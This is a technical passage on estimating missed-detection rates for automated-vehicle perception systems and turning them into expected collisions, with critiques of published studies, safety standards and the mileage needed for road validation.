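A detector can lose an object after recognising it. Two detectors running at ten frames a second could both detect the car ahead in 90% of frames, but one might miss every tenth frame while the other loses the car for one full second in every ten. At 15 m/s, a vehicle using the second detector travels 15 metres during each gap.

Piazzoni and colleagues tested the effect of such gaps in simulation. They connected Apollo's decision software to a driving simulator but replaced the sensor data with the true positions of other road users, from which they could remove objects. The car followed another vehicle to a red light at 7, 10 or 15 m/s. The Markov chain removed the vehicle ahead from the position data for different shares of the time, in gaps averaging up to ten seconds. Each experiment had at least 30 runs.

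The share of runs without a collision rose as Apollo received detections in more frames, up to about 75% of frames, and then stayed flat. The longest gap between detections had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low share of detections if all the gaps were short. These results come from scatter plots of one system in one kind of situation, so 75% isn't a safe minimum for other cars.

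A second scenario gave almost the opposite result. A pedestrian crossed the road, and Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to connect the detection with earlier ones. Each time, it treated the pedestrian as a new object and restarted its speed estimate. As the chance of this approached one half per frame, Apollo could no longer predict where the pedestrian was going and didn't brake. The results probably differ because the vehicle ahead was always in the car's path, whereas Apollo had to predict that the pedestrian would enter it. For a crossing pedestrian, frequent short interruptions in tracking can be as dangerous as a long gap.

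Later work supports both results. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines deliberate interference with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. When the vehicle ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after detection had resumed, because the controller treated the vehicle ahead as newly detected. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels nearly 17 metres in 0.6 seconds.

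Gaps of this length may be common. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models how long a car misses a hazard before either detecting it or crashing. For fast driving between junctions, the rate used in the model implies that this lasts 0.8 seconds on average, twice as long as the gap that delayed braking in the lidar study.

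*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) compares scattered and persistent errors more directly. In 18,356 simulations, a car had to cross a street where five vehicles had the right of way. The researchers injected six types of error, including missed vehicles, invented vehicles and delays. For each type, they chose at random whether the error was present, either anew in every control cycle (about 14.5 milliseconds) or once for the whole run. Both methods used the same probabilities, from 1% to 50%.

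Errors drawn once per run raised the odds of a collision to 3.86 times the baseline. Errors drawn afresh in each cycle were less dangerous, as the 2020 study would suggest, but still raised the odds to 2.34 times the baseline. Both figures pool all six error types, so they don't isolate the effect of misses, but missed vehicles were the most dangerous type overall, at 5.20 times the baseline odds. The simple controller kept recalculating when it could cross, so it may have kept changing its plan when a vehicle was detected in some cycles and missed in others.

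### Are occasional detections enough?

*A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that warns drivers of emergency vehicles. Its four wide-angle cameras cover all directions around the car. In one test the car stood still, and the team placed a second car with a small blue light at 24 angles and increasing distances. The table gives the share of frames in which the system detected the light, averaged over all angles.

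| Distance | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 20 m | 100% | 100% |
| 30 m | 98.3% | 100% |
| 40 m | 63.4% | 99.2% |
| 50 m | 22.9% | 93.1% |
| 60 m | 6.4% | 59.3% |
| 70 m | 0% | 31.2% |
| 80 m | – | 1.4% |

The team argues that the low detection rates at long range are acceptable because a few valid frames within some interval are enough to alert the driver. This would be a strong argument if the frames were independent. At 50 metres by day, the chance of missing ten frames in a row would then be 0.771^10, or 7%, and the chance of missing 20 in a row would be 0.6%.

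But the average over angles could hide some angles at which the system never detects the light. The rate would be 22.9% if the system detected the light in about 23% of frames at every angle, or if it detected the light in nearly every frame at five or six of the 24 angles and never at the others. In the second case, a vehicle at one of those other angles would stay undetected at that distance however many frames the cameras took. Detection rates for each angle would show which case is closer to the truth.

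The argument also depends on how early the car must detect the light. To stop for a parked emergency vehicle at 50 km/h, a driver or system needs to know about it 26 metres away, where this detector works almost perfectly. At 100 km/h, emergency braking must start at least 59 metres away. If we interpolate between the distances in the table and assume ten independent frames a second, the system would detect the light too late in about 90% of approaches by day and 4% at night. Both figures would be worse if missed frames cluster. The team chose a small, weak light to make the test harder, and a larger one would improve the results.

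In moving tests at 20 to 50 km/h, the system detected the light in 90% to 100% of frames, and the team concludes that at least one valid frame is always available. Each scenario had 10 to 20 passes. Even if every pass produced a detection in time, the 95% upper bound on the missed-encounter rate would be 14% for 20 passes and 26% for 10. All the passes used the same light, so they provide little evidence about other emergency vehicles.

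If the system acts on a single frame, every false detection also becomes a false alert. Four cameras at ten images a second produce 144,000 images an hour. If the detector reported a non-existent light in one image out of 10,000, the driver would get about 14 false alerts an hour. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues report that 94.9% of their detector's detections were correct, but they measured this on images of emergency vehicles, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate on ordinary streets.

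Occasional detections may well be enough for a system that only alerts the driver to an approaching ambulance at town speeds, but the tests don't support relying on them to stop a fast car.

### What tracking adds

Most driving systems use a *tracker*, software that links detections of the same object across successive frames. After a missed frame, the tracker predicts where the object should be and keeps the object on its list for a while. It also estimates the object's speed, which a single image can't provide. A tracker that keeps a vehicle on its list for a second after the last detection could have bridged the 0.4-second gaps in the highway tests, provided the vehicle didn't brake sharply during the gap.

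A tracker can't help with an object the detector has never reported. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* says that a tracker can't fix a false negative, but that knowing how the detector fails can help the system handle tracked objects while they are undetected.

Trackers can also delay recognition, because many filter out false detections by waiting for several hits before they accept an object. Suppose a tracker needs three hits in a row, and misses are independent at 10% per frame. The chance that ten frames contain no such run is about one in 190, compared with one in ten billion when a single hit is enough. The upper limit of Vaicenavicius and colleagues also no longer applies, because a hit in the last useful frame may come too late to complete the run. The tester should therefore score the tracker's output, with the settings that the car will use.

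### What a second sensor adds

The miss rates of two sensors can be multiplied only if their misses are independent. In that case, if a camera and a radar each miss 1% of encounters, a car that brakes when either one reports something would miss only one encounter in 10,000. Independence would also reduce the testing needed. Showing directly that a system misses fewer than one encounter in a million takes about three million encounters without a miss. With two independent sensors, it would be enough to show that each misses fewer than one in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 encounters per sensor without a miss if the two tests share the 5% risk of error.

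Multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the two sensors have the same miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is

*p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*).

Gottschalk and colleagues measured this correlation for neural networks that classify handwritten characters and small images. Even networks with different designs and separate training data had a correlation close to 0.60. At that correlation, two classifiers that each miss 1% of encounters would both miss about 0.6%, which is 60 times the rate found by multiplying their miss rates. Training the networks to fail differently could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving them different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to justify multiplying the miss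 rates.

These were toy problems, and a radar differs from a camera much more than one view of a digit differs from another. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that light determines what a camera records but shouldn't affect lidar. They expect the remaining errors to be nearly independent once the weather and the layout of the scene are fixed. But weather varies on the road. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in dense fog, where a camera and a lidar each miss half of all pedestrians, that each misses 0.5% in clear air, and that their errors are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses about 1% overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in about 0.25% of encounters, which is about 25 times the product of their overall miss rates.

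The correct calculation multiplies the first sensor's miss rate by the second sensor's miss rate *in the encounters that the first one missed*. In the fog example, the lidar misses 25% of those, compared with 1% of all encounters. A team can estimate this rate by collecting encounters that the camera missed and checking how many the lidar also missed. If the lidar catches all of 29 independent camera misses, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of such encounters. That is a much weaker claim than 1%, but it doesn't assume that the two sensors fail independently.

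The miss rate also depends on how the car combines the sensors. If it brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, which reduces false alarms, a miss by either one causes a missed encounter. Two sensors with independent miss rates of 1% then have a combined miss rate of about 2%.

### How to score an encounter

Neither the per-frame miss rate nor a formula reliably gives the missed-encounter rate, so testers should count whole encounters. An encounter starts when the object first becomes visible within the sensors' intended range, and it counts as one trial however many frames it contains. Before the test, the team sets the recognition deadline for each speed, using the actual car's deceleration and delay, and decides what counts as recognition. For most cars, that will be the moment the tracker confirms the object.

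Popov and colleagues distinguish hazards that the car detects on time, detects late or never detects. In a miss-rate test, the last two count as missed encounters, but recording them separately helps engineers because fixing late detections may require a faster tracker, while fixing complete misses may require a better classifier. An encounter is also a miss if the car detects the object early, loses track of it and doesn't detect it again in time to brake.

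Recording the distance at first recognition and the longest gap afterwards lets the team rescore the same data for another speed or braking system. If a car at 50 km/h first recognises a pedestrian at 20 metres, it has to brake at 5.2 m/s² after the 0.1-second delay, which is within the limit for emergency braking but not for normal braking. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a similar measure, the peak braking that a missed object would require. On two public sets of driving recordings, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend such scores for finding important failures but warn that the scores don't replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

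In more complicated situations such as a left turn across traffic, there may be no single deadline. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose defining *hazardous misperception patterns*, the sequences of errors that would lead to a crash in a particular situation. One pattern might be a failure to detect a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. Engineers work out by analysis and experiment which patterns are dangerous for their car, and testers then count how often the perception system produces them.

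The binomial formulas also apply when each trial is an encounter. For example, 299 approaches without a miss support a missed-encounter rate below 1%. Those approaches may contain 2,990 useful frames, but treating the frames as independent trials would give a bound of 0.1% on the per-frame miss rate, not the missed-encounter rate. Several approaches to the same parked car also belong in one group, like repeated runs of one scene.

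Some objects appear too late for the car to stop, however good the classifier is. If a child steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can't stop in time even if the classifier recognises the child in the first frame. These encounters should have their own category, because counting them as misses would attribute the effects of the street layout to the classifier, and leaving them out of the report would make the road look safer than it is.

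## From missed encounters to expected events on the road

A test of whole encounters gives a result such as "at most one missed pedestrian in 100". To estimate how many collisions and serious injuries this would mean for a car or a fleet, a team also needs to know how often cars meet pedestrians they must react to, how often a miss leads to a collision, and how often the collision seriously injures someone. The hard part of combining these numbers is not the multiplication but making sure that they describe the same events and that the final answer reflects the uncertainty in each one.

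### The four factors

For one class of object in one condition,

expected serious injuries per mile = *e* × *m* × *c* × *h*.

Here *e* is the encounter rate per mile, *m* is the missed-encounter rate, *c* is the chance that a missed encounter ends in a collision, and *h* is the chance that the collision causes a serious injury. Leaving out *h* gives expected collisions, and leaving out both *c* and *h* gives expected missed encounters.

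An encounter has to be defined the same way in *e* and *m*. If the test used only pedestrians who step into the car's path, the encounter rate must count only those. Counting everyone on the pavement might inflate the rate, and therefore the result, fiftyfold.

The factor *c* applies only to encounters that the classifier has missed, and these are often hard for people too. A driver might brake in time for 99% of all pedestrians but for only half of those that a camera misses in the dark. If the miss rate was measured with the camera and radar together, the team can't count the radar again as something that might prevent the collision.

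With several classes and conditions, the team calculates the product for each and adds the results:

expected serious injuries per mile = Σ *e*ₖ × *m*ₖ × *c*ₖ × *h*ₖ.

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| | Encounters per car per year | Miss rate | Collisions per miss | Serious injuries per collision | Serious injuries per year, 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians by day | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 |
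| Pedestrians at night | 15 | 1% | 0.5% | 40% | 3 |
| Stopped vehicles on motorways | 5 | 0.5% | 2% | 20% | 1 |

The total is 4.1 serious injuries a year. Pedestrians at night make up an eighth of the encounters but nearly three quarters of the injuries. If the team averaged each factor over all 120 encounters and then multiplied the averages, it would get 0.9 injuries a year, less than a quarter of the correct total. This figure is too low because the classifier misses most often in conditions where a miss is also more dangerous.

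### From 300 trials to a fleet

Suppose a classifier recognises the object in time in each of 300 independent encounters. The 95% upper bound on its missed-encounter rate is then 0.99%. For illustration, assume that each car has one such encounter per 100 miles and drives 12,000 miles a year, and that one missed encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision.

| Quantity per year | Calculation | Result |
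|---|---|---|
| Encounters per car | 12,000 ÷ 100 | 120 |
| Missed encounters per car | 120 × 1% | up to 1.2 |
| Missed encounters, 10,000 cars | 1.2 × 10,000 | up to 12,000 |
| Collisions, 10,000 cars | 12,000 ÷ 1,000 | up to 12 |

The figure of 12 collisions a year is an upper bound, so reporting it as the expected number makes the classifier look worse than the evidence suggests. Reporting no expected collisions, because the measured miss rate is zero, makes it look better. A Bayesian estimate lies in between. After 300 trials without a miss, the average miss rate is 0.17% with the Jeffreys prior, or about two collisions a year, and 0.33% with a uniform prior, or about four.

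If the other assumptions are right, 300 trials can't rule out 12 collisions a year. After 3,000 trials without a miss, the upper bound would fall to 1.2 a year, even though the classifier would be no safer. The bound is just as sensitive to the assumed share of misses that end in a collision. If that share were one in 100, the bound from the original test would be 120 a year.

### The chance of at least one event

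If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the chance of at least one event is

1 − e^(−μ).

The next table applies this formula to the upper bounds in the illustration.

| Event in one year | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One car misses an encounter | 1.2 | 70% |
| One car has a collision | 0.0012 | 0.12% |
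| A fleet of 100 has a collision | 0.12 | 11% |
| A fleet of 10,000 has a collision | 12 | over 99.99% |

A risk that an owner may never notice can therefore be a near certainty for the manufacturer. If the fleet's expected number of collisions is 12 a year, chance alone would produce 20 or more in about one year out of 50.

The Poisson assumptions are doubtful for sensors. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) describes effects on two time scales. Errors cluster over a few seconds, as missed frames do, and weather changes the error rate over minutes or hours.

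Counting whole encounters deals with much of the first effect, but vehicles in a fleet still share weather and software. In an extreme invented case, a fleet has 20 collisions in one severe winter each decade and none in the other years, an average of two a year. The Poisson formula gives an 86% chance of at least one collision in any year, but the true chance is 10%. The expected number is still two a year, because expected numbers add whether or not the events are independent.

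### Where the numbers come from

Encounter rates can come from recordings of ordinary driving, roadside counts or traffic statistics. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that this evidence can come from sources other than the cars that supply the perception data, so a team can combine laboratory tests with public data about the roads where the car will drive. They suggest a Poisson model for observed stretches of road that differ in length, with the expected number of obstacles proportional to length.

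A team shouldn't use the classifier it is testing to count encounters. If the classifier misses 20% of cyclists, its logs will omit those encounters, which are the ones that matter.

Salay and colleagues suggest sources of data on the conditions that affect a classifier: weather records for rain and visibility, and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of vehicles. They also note that the encounter rate can depend on the classifier. A car that avoids busy roads because its detector does badly there will have fewer encounters on them.

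To estimate *c*, they suggest simulating randomly chosen dangerous situations, inserting misses at random and counting the crashes. The cautious alternative is to set *c* to 1, which counts every miss as a collision. In the 300-trial illustration, that would raise the bound from 12 collisions a year to 12,000. The assumed value of one in 1,000 therefore needs strong evidence of its own. Showing with 95% confidence that *c* is below that value would take 2,995 independent missed encounters without a collision.

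The chance of serious harm is usually estimated from accident data that relate injuries to speed. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) treats a collision as severe if the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h at impact, and calls this only a first-order estimate. One threshold can't serve every class, since a pedestrian can be seriously injured in an impact that would barely hurt a car's occupants.

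### Carrying the uncertainty through

Vaicenavicius and colleagues give a braking example with upper limits of 0.01 obstacles per kilometre and 0.001 misses per obstacle. Multiplying these limits gives fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If each limit has a 5% risk of being too low, the product has at most a 10% risk of being too low, because at least one of the limits must be too low for the product to be. This holds even if the two data sets are related.

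If four estimated factors are multiplied together and each has a 95% bound, the bounds support only 80% confidence in the product. To reach 95% overall, each factor would need a 98.75% bound. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would then take 437 trials without a miss, instead of 299.

In the 300-trial illustration, only the miss rate had a confidence bound, and the other two factors were assumptions. Suppose now that the encounter rate comes from ten encounters in 1,000 miles, and the collision rate from five collisions in 5,000 simulated misses. These data give the same estimates as before, one encounter per 100 miles and one collision per 1,000 misses. Splitting the 5% risk equally between the three factors gives these upper bounds:

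| Factor | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per 100 miles | 1 | 1.9 |
| Missed-encounter rate | 0% | 1.36% |
| Collisions per 1,000 misses | 1 | 2.5 |

The bound for 10,000 cars rises from 12 collisions a year to about 77. This is pessimistic because it assumes that all three true values are at their upper limits together. A Bayesian calculation avoids this assumption by drawing a value for each factor from its posterior distribution, multiplying the three, and repeating this many times. With Jeffreys priors, 95% of the products are below about nine collisions a year. Changing only the miss rate's prior to a uniform one raises that limit to about 15.

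*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a team leaves out the intervals. In a simulator, a car with automatic braking approached a stationary car from 50 metres away at 20 m/s and came too close in 330 of 500 runs. The 95% interval for the true failure rate was therefore 62% to 70%. The researchers then tried to predict this rate from the detector's performance at different distances, which they had measured in separate runs.

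Ranges predicted from the measured detection rates alone never contained the true failure rate, whatever the width of the distance bands. The paper's own method uses an exact interval for each band, splits the risk of error across the bands, and allows for changes in detection within a band. Its predicted ranges contained the true rate at every band width. But the method treats 181,000 frames as independent when they came from 500 approaches to the same red Toyota Prius, so the result is weaker evidence for other cars and places.

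### Failure on demand

Engineers who design industrial safety systems use the first two factors of the chain under different names. IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that have to act when something else goes wrong. A *demand* is an occasion on which the system must act. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the commission's formula for systems that rarely have to act:

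hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand.

An encounter is a demand, and the missed-encounter rate is the probability of failure on demand. The formula requires the protection system to be adequately independent of whatever creates the demands. Heavy rain can undermine that independence, because it makes vehicles ahead stop suddenly and also makes them harder to recognise.

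The standard defines four *safety integrity levels*, with level 4 the strictest. Intertek (2026) lists separate limits for systems with few demands and systems with many.

| Level | Few demands: failures per demand | Many demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
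| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The bound of 0.99% from 300 trials is just inside the level 2 range in the column for few demands. However, the IEC definition limits that column to systems with at most one demand a year, and the car in the illustration has 120. If the car averages 30 mph, it drives for 400 hours a year, so 1.2 missed encounters a year amount to 0.003 per hour, which is 300 times the highest rate allowed for level 1.

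The choice between the two measures isn't always clear. The Norwegian university NTNU and research institute SINTEF note that IEC 61511, a related standard, permits either measure for systems with frequent demands but gives no guidance on how to choose.

Classifiers also fail for different reasons than the hardware these measures usually describe. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the average probability of failure on demand as an average over the time between regular tests. A valve, for example, may break unnoticed and stay broken until the next test, so testing it more often reduces the risk. A classifier that misses pedestrians in dark clothing will keep missing them however often a garage inspects the car. The formula also applies to classifiers, but a low miss rate isn't enough to claim a safety integrity level.

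### Acceptance criteria in ISO 21448

A car can miss a pedestrian even when all its hardware works as designed. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases. Its subject is the *safety of the intended functionality*, defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate specification or performance. In this standard, an *acceptance criterion* represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a *validation target* is a value a team uses to argue that the system meets the criterion.

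*Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022) notes that existing methods rely heavily on fatality databases and recordings of ordinary driving. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the standard's example of automatic braking. The hazard is a false alarm, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The criterion is that such braking must happen no more often than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers.

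The team first divides the total distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 100 billion km and 50,000 collisions, the benchmark is one collision per 2 million km. A safety factor of two makes the criterion one unnecessary braking event per 4 million km. Under the Poisson model, driving three times that distance, or 12 million km, without such an event shows with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the criterion.

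The standard lets teams justify a criterion in several other ways, such as requiring the new system to be at least as good as an existing one, or reducing the risk as far as is reasonably possible. The choice affects the limit and therefore how much testing is needed.

A team can work backwards from a limit on collisions to a limit on misses. Suppose the 10,000 cars in the fleet illustration, which together drive 120 million miles a year, must have fewer than one collision a year. They have 1.2 million encounters a year, and one miss in 1,000 ends in a collision, so the missed-encounter rate must be below one in 1,200. A team can show this with 3,594 encounters and no misses. Showing by driving alone that the fleet meets the collision limit would take about 360 million miles without a collision. Most of the reduction comes from assuming the rates of encounters per mile and collisions per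 miss, which need their own evidence.

ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" for a limit on one part of a system, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard doesn't define it. The paper also reviews earlier work on these targets and finds no study of whether a target met in one condition is also met in another.

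According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), the standard also doesn't define hazardous behaviour, although its definitions of several other terms depend on it. The standard formally defines acceptance criteria in terms of harm to people but also applies them to hazards and to the vehicle's behaviour. In the fleet illustration, a limit of "one per million miles" would be 1,000 times stricter for missed encounters than for collisions, so a team should state which event its limit applies to.

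Putze and colleagues also question the standard's definition of controllability, which corresponds roughly to the factor *c*. The standard defines it as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of people, such as the driver or a pedestrian. In a car without an attentive driver, the system itself may have to prevent the collision, so they propose including the system's reactions too.

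The total risk also includes a sum for false alarms, which have their own rate, chance of collision and chance of harm. Lowering a detector's threshold reduces the sum for misses and raises the sum for false alarms. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* models a car that must stop for a pedestrian at a crossing and must not stop otherwise. Even in this simple case, the detector that finds the largest share of pedestrians may not give the safest system.

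### Three missed vehicles in 1.4 hours

Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye apply a version of the chain to cars following other vehicles on German motorways. They multiply the rate of severe perception errors by the share of time in which such an error would cause a collision. The inverse of the result is the average time between severe collisions.

That share comes from an analysis of drone recordings of human drivers. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car was less than five seconds from hitting it.

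| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Weighting the last column by driving time gives 0.199. The paper prints 0.176 for this factor, the value for the middle speed range alone, but its next sentence gives 19.9%. The required error rates also match 0.199, so 0.176 is probably a copying error.

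The target is 1 million hours between severe collisions, compared with about 130,000 hours for human drivers on German motorways. To reach it, the car can have at most five severe misses per million hours, or one every 200,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 hours of representative recordings without a severe miss.

Oboril and colleagues tested their method on 1.4 hours of recordings, in which a lidar-based detector had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. They divide 17 by 5,040 seconds and report 12.1 errors per second, but the correct unit is errors per hour. Their final result, 1,523 seconds between collisions, is close to the 1,488 seconds that the hourly rate gives, so the mistake affects only the printed unit.

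Counting frames instead of misses has a much larger effect. The next table shows the calculation both ways, using the factor 0.199 and exact Poisson intervals for the counts.

| What counts as an event | Events per hour | Time between collisions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each missed frame (17) | 12.1 | 25 minutes | 15 to 43 minutes |
| Each continuous miss (3) | 2.1 | 2.3 hours | 48 minutes to 11 hours |

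The two intervals do not overlap. The interval from the frame count is narrower only because it counts 17 frames from three misses as 17 independent events. Three events are too few to estimate the collision rate to within a factor of ten. Even the wider interval leaves out uncertainty in the driving data, and it is valid only if the three misses were independent.

Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives the same error rate for one miss lasting 500 frames as for 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the consequences would be very different. They planned to include the duration of errors in later work.

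The model also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Suppose it rains heavily for 10% of driving time, and that rain makes misses ten times as frequent and dangerous situations twice as frequent. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average rate of dangerous situations would then understate the collision rate by 28%. The drone recordings add another uncertainty because they show human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a longer distance would be in danger less often.

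These figures don't describe a car on sale. The detector was an academic one that worked without cameras or radar and found about 90% of objects. The recordings didn't come from motorways. For each miss, the researchers assumed the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead is standing still and the car is travelling at the speed limit. The example shows how the calculation works, and how little 1.4 hours of data can establish about a limit of one miss in 200,000 hours.

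### A stopped car in a crowded street

Salay and colleagues build a similar chain into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They multiply the frequency of a dangerous situation, the chance of a hazardous pattern of misses in that situation, and the chance of a crash after that pattern. Their example uses the same lidar detector, PointPillars, in a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h in a small German city.

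A simulation and the physics of braking show that the detector must miss the stopped vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a crash. The tracker keeps the vehicle on its list for the first nine missed frames, and losing it for five more interrupts the braking for too long. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. The analysis sets the chance of a crash after 14 misses to 1, which is cautious because scattered misses may not cause one.

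They test crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, separately from the rest.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit per frame, 99% interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes than in uncrowded ones, but the final bound for crowded scenes is about 180 times higher. The small sample of crowded scenes widens the interval, and the requirement of 14 misses magnifies the difference. With the measured rates instead, crowded scenes would look about six times safer than uncrowded ones. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of encounters but contribute 89% of the combined bound, which is about one hazardous encounter in 10,000. Collecting more frames from crowded scenes would be the easiest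 way to lower the combined bound.

Salay and colleagues assume one encounter every 500 metres and give a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The car processes ten frames a second, so this amounts to one crash in about 5,000 km.

The interval for crowded scenes uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable here because 4.5% of 67 frames is only three misses. The exact 99% interval extends to 15.4% instead of 11.0%. With 15.4% in the same formula, the chance of a hazardous encounter in a crowded scene rises from one in 485 to about one in 28, and the overall bound becomes one crash in about 320 km.

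The formula also assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Without this assumption, a miss rate of 6.7% still limits the average to 3.7 missed frames per approach, so at most 26% of approaches can have 14 or more missed frames. Depending on how the misses cluster, the bound for uncrowded scenes could range from one in 87,000 to about one in four.

Salay and colleagues think misses in different frames can be treated as independent for typical cars, but not for unusual ones. If the detector misses an unusual car in one frame, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. They suggest a separate formula for such cars. If the detector could never recognise one stopped vehicle in 1,000, it would miss at least 0.1% of encounters, ten times the combined bound of one in 10,000. Such vehicles would account for only one or two of the 77 misses in the uncrowded frames, too few to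 notice from the miss rate alone.

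## Checking the prediction against road driving

The calculation from miss rate to collisions uses several assumed values, and only road driving tests them all together. The fleet illustration gave at most 12 collisions a year for 10,000 cars driving a total of 120 million miles. If the fleet had 25 in a year, chance would be a poor explanation, because a fleet that averages 12 has 25 or more in fewer than one year in 1,000. At least one factor in the calculation must be too low, but the total doesn't show which.

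Agreement is weaker evidence because errors can cancel. If the team estimates the miss rate at half its true value and the share of misses that end in a collision at twice its true value, the predicted number of collisions will look right until one of the true values changes. Checking missed encounters as well as collisions would reveal such errors. The check on missed encounters would also take far fewer miles, since the illustration allows one missed encounter per 10,000 miles and one collision per 10 million.

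### The miles needed without an event

The rule of three works for miles as well as trials. If events follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is e^(−λ*m*), so the distance that supports a rate below λ at 95% confidence is

*m* = −ln 0.05 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, contains the best-known calculation of this kind for self-driving cars. It uses US rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

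| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

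A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release.

The plan in the first row has low power, like any zero-event plan. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

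The required distance depends on the benchmark death rate, which changes from year to year. It would be 173 million miles at the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and 250 million at an illustrative rate of 1.2. A national average also includes motorways, motorcycles and country roads, so it may be the wrong standard for a taxi service in a few cities.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

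A team that has tested its car in simulators and on tracks has some evidence about it before road driving begins. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends a 2019 conference paper on how to use this evidence. A Bayesian calculation normally needs a complete prior distribution, which few teams could justify for events as rare as deaths. The paper's method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, needs only partial beliefs. The team states how confident it is that the car meets an engineering goal, and the lowest death rate that any car could achieve. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

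In their main example, the goal is ε = 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, 100 times better than the human rate *p*. The team is 90% confident that the car meets this goal, so θ = 0.9, and wants to claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If no deaths occur, the most pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to rule out by driving. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

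θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)].

A team that starts out 90% confident reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND distance. If it starts out only 10% confident, it needs 476 million miles. The formula gives the same distance as the RAND calculation when the prior confidence is about 50%.

The saving therefore depends on how well the team can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple backup systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A classifier test with a few thousand trials is far too small to justify it. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the cars drive.

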